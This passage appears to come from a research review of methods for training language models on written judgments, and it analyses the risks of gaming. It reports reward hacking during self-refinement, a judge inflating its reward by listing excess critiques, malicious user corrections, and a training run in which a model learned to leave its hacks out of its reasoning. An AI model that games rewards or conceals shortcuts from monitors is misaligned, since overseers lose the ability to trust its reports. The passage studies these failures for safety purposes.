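The pull of the reference model is less dependable because it weakens with each round. Maximum-likelihood training doesn't protect against gaming, because the judge's preferences determine which answers are paired with praise in the data. More detailed praise might help if writing it made the judge check the answer more carefully. When Luo and colleagues requested concision, the answers kept getting shorter until they collapsed, which shows that repeated rounds can exploit the wording of praise even when the judge's praise is truthful.

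The other methods create different amounts of pressure to game the judgments. Forward prediction with the judgment-only loss creates almost none, because it doesn't reward the model for earning praise. Self-distillation by rescoring doesn't explicitly reward praise either, but it trains the student towards whatever the self-teacher would write to satisfy the complaint, which could be a cosmetic change. Pseudo-improvement and self-distillation by rewriting are as easy to game as the selector or reward that assesses the new answers.

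### Little direct evidence

There is little direct evidence on whether training with written judgments teaches models to flatter or manipulate the judge. Many of the experiments use mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program can check the result, and few measure flattery. The evidence on sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, but sycophancy does not depend on numerical scores. If a judge prefers answers that agree with the user, it will also praise those answers more in writing.

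The closest evidence comes from revision at run time. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model wrote an essay, another commented on it and scored it, and the first used the comments to revise it. People later scored the essays by the same criteria. The paper finds that the two sets of scores can diverge significantly during revision, which it calls reward hacking, without any change to the model's weights.

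This is worrying for ILF and self-distillation by rewriting, because both train on answers revised in this way. If the judge rates the revisions more highly than people do, training can make that difference permanent. But the evaluator gave scores as well as comments, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the comments.

Models that write judgments can also game their own training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes attempts to train a judge by rewarding it for critiques that resemble human ones. At first the reward was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, since a long enough list will include the right ones. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

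The researchers switched from recall to F1, which also counts how many of the judge's points match the human's. If a human makes two points and the judge covers both in a list of 20, recall is 100% but F1 is only 18%. After longer training, the judge began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward for similarity rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the model that measured similarity to check for repetition first. Although the human critiques were in words, training depended on a number calculated from them, and the judge exploited the way that number was calculated.

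Users who write judgments may also try to manipulate the model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that self-distillation from users' replies can't by itself distinguish benign replies from adversarial ones. The method's protection against irrelevant replies doesn't help, because a malicious correction is relevant to the answer and can greatly change the self-teacher's predictions. The paper suggests adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback. This might work against crude attacks, but a plausible false correction would be harder to catch.

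### Using judgments to repair a score

Another approach accepts that a score can be gamed and keeps repairing it with new judgments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton consider tasks that an expert can judge well but not often enough to supervise a whole training run. A cheaper model learns from the expert's judgments and provides a proxy reward. The basic procedure is to train the policy on the proxy until the expert's opinion of its answers starts to fall, collect new judgments, update the proxy and continue.

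Stronger language models served as the expert. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, which Claude Opus 4.1 judged. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged. Training directly on the expert's scores, with around 100,000 samples, raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of each gain the proxies recovered and how many fewer expert samples they needed.

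| Proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on the judgments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the judgments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The savings from fine-tuning are large, especially for Haiku. The rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where a proxy with only the expert's instructions did at least as well. Fine-tuned proxies were robust enough for Ye and Benton to update them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for signs of over-optimisation. When they used the rubrics, they had the expert assess 100 samples after every 50 training steps, because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

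They also explain when training on a proxy should help. If a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

η × E[R_expert × A_proxy]

where η is the size of the step, R_expert is the expert's score and A_proxy is the proxy's advantage. Suppose that the expert gives three equally likely stories 80, 60 and 40. If the proxy's advantages are +10, 0 and −10, the average product is 133 and the expert's score should rise. If the policy finds stories on which the proxy's ranking is reversed, the average is −133 and further training makes the stories worse.

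In the experiments, agreement between the proxy and the expert fell during training, and it fell faster with proxies that were easier to game. The expert's scores sometimes dropped while agreement was still positive, so agreement was an imperfect warning. Measuring it accurately also took about 1,000 samples, a large part of the budget for methods that use fewer resources.

The best evidence that the words help comes from a proxy trained to predict only the expert's scores. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run on full judgments, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. The proxy trained on the full judgments was much more robust. A proxy trained on the expert's comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

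The two proxies in this comparison differed in more than their training data. The one trained on full judgments wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score directly, so some of the robustness may come from the extra reasoning. Ye and Benton also tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

The experiments also couldn't detect answers that fooled the expert, because the expert's score defined success. Even the expert's scores stopped being a good target when Ye and Benton trained on them for too long. The policy suffered "mode collapse", in which a model's answers lose their variety, and Ye and Benton had to choose a stopping point by hand. Fresh judgments can correct a proxy that has drifted away from the expert, but they can't correct a weakness that the proxy and the expert share.

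### When judgments reach the model's reasoning

Gaming is harder to detect if training also teaches the model to stop mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

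If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

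The effect may differ between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Under the same penalty, a model with less control might hide less.

Google's result came from a numerical penalty, and no comparable test has used written judgments. But a written judgment could have the same effect if the judge reads the model's reasoning and the method trains on it. For example, a judge might complain about hard-coding after a coding model writes "I'll hard-code the expected output" in its reasoning and then does so.

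CUT could make this worse by penalising the announcement while fine-tuning the model on the hard-coded program. The announcement is much more probable under the complaint than under praise, so CUT would probably mark it as faulty. But once the announcement is in the text, the program is the obvious continuation under either judgment, so CUT may not mark it. Rescoring has a similar problem, because the self-teacher may give the announcement a very low probability but still predict the program once the announcement is in its context.

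In hindsight relabelling, the risk comes from the judge's wording. Luo and colleagues allow the answer to include the model's thinking, so a judge may criticise shortcuts that the thinking mentions and praise answers whose shortcuts go unmentioned. Prompting the trained model for a praised answer then favours answers that don't mention their shortcuts. In pseudo-improvement and self-distillation by rewriting, the rewrite may remove the mention of a shortcut but keep the shortcut itself, and that rewrite enters training if the selector or reward misses the shortcut.

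Forward prediction with the judgment-only loss is the safest of these methods, since it doesn't train the model to write or avoid any part of the answer. It could still teach the model which admissions attract complaints. If reinforcement learning runs alongside it, as in Song and colleagues' method, a reward that depends on the reasoning would bring back direct pressure on what the model writes.

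These risks complicate the 2023 argument that judgments are safer because they can address the model's process. Judges can still usefully comment on the working that users will see, but developers also read a model's private reasoning to check for cheating. As a precaution, they can hide that reasoning from the judge and exclude it from the loss. A separate monitor can still read it, as long as its comments aren't used in training.
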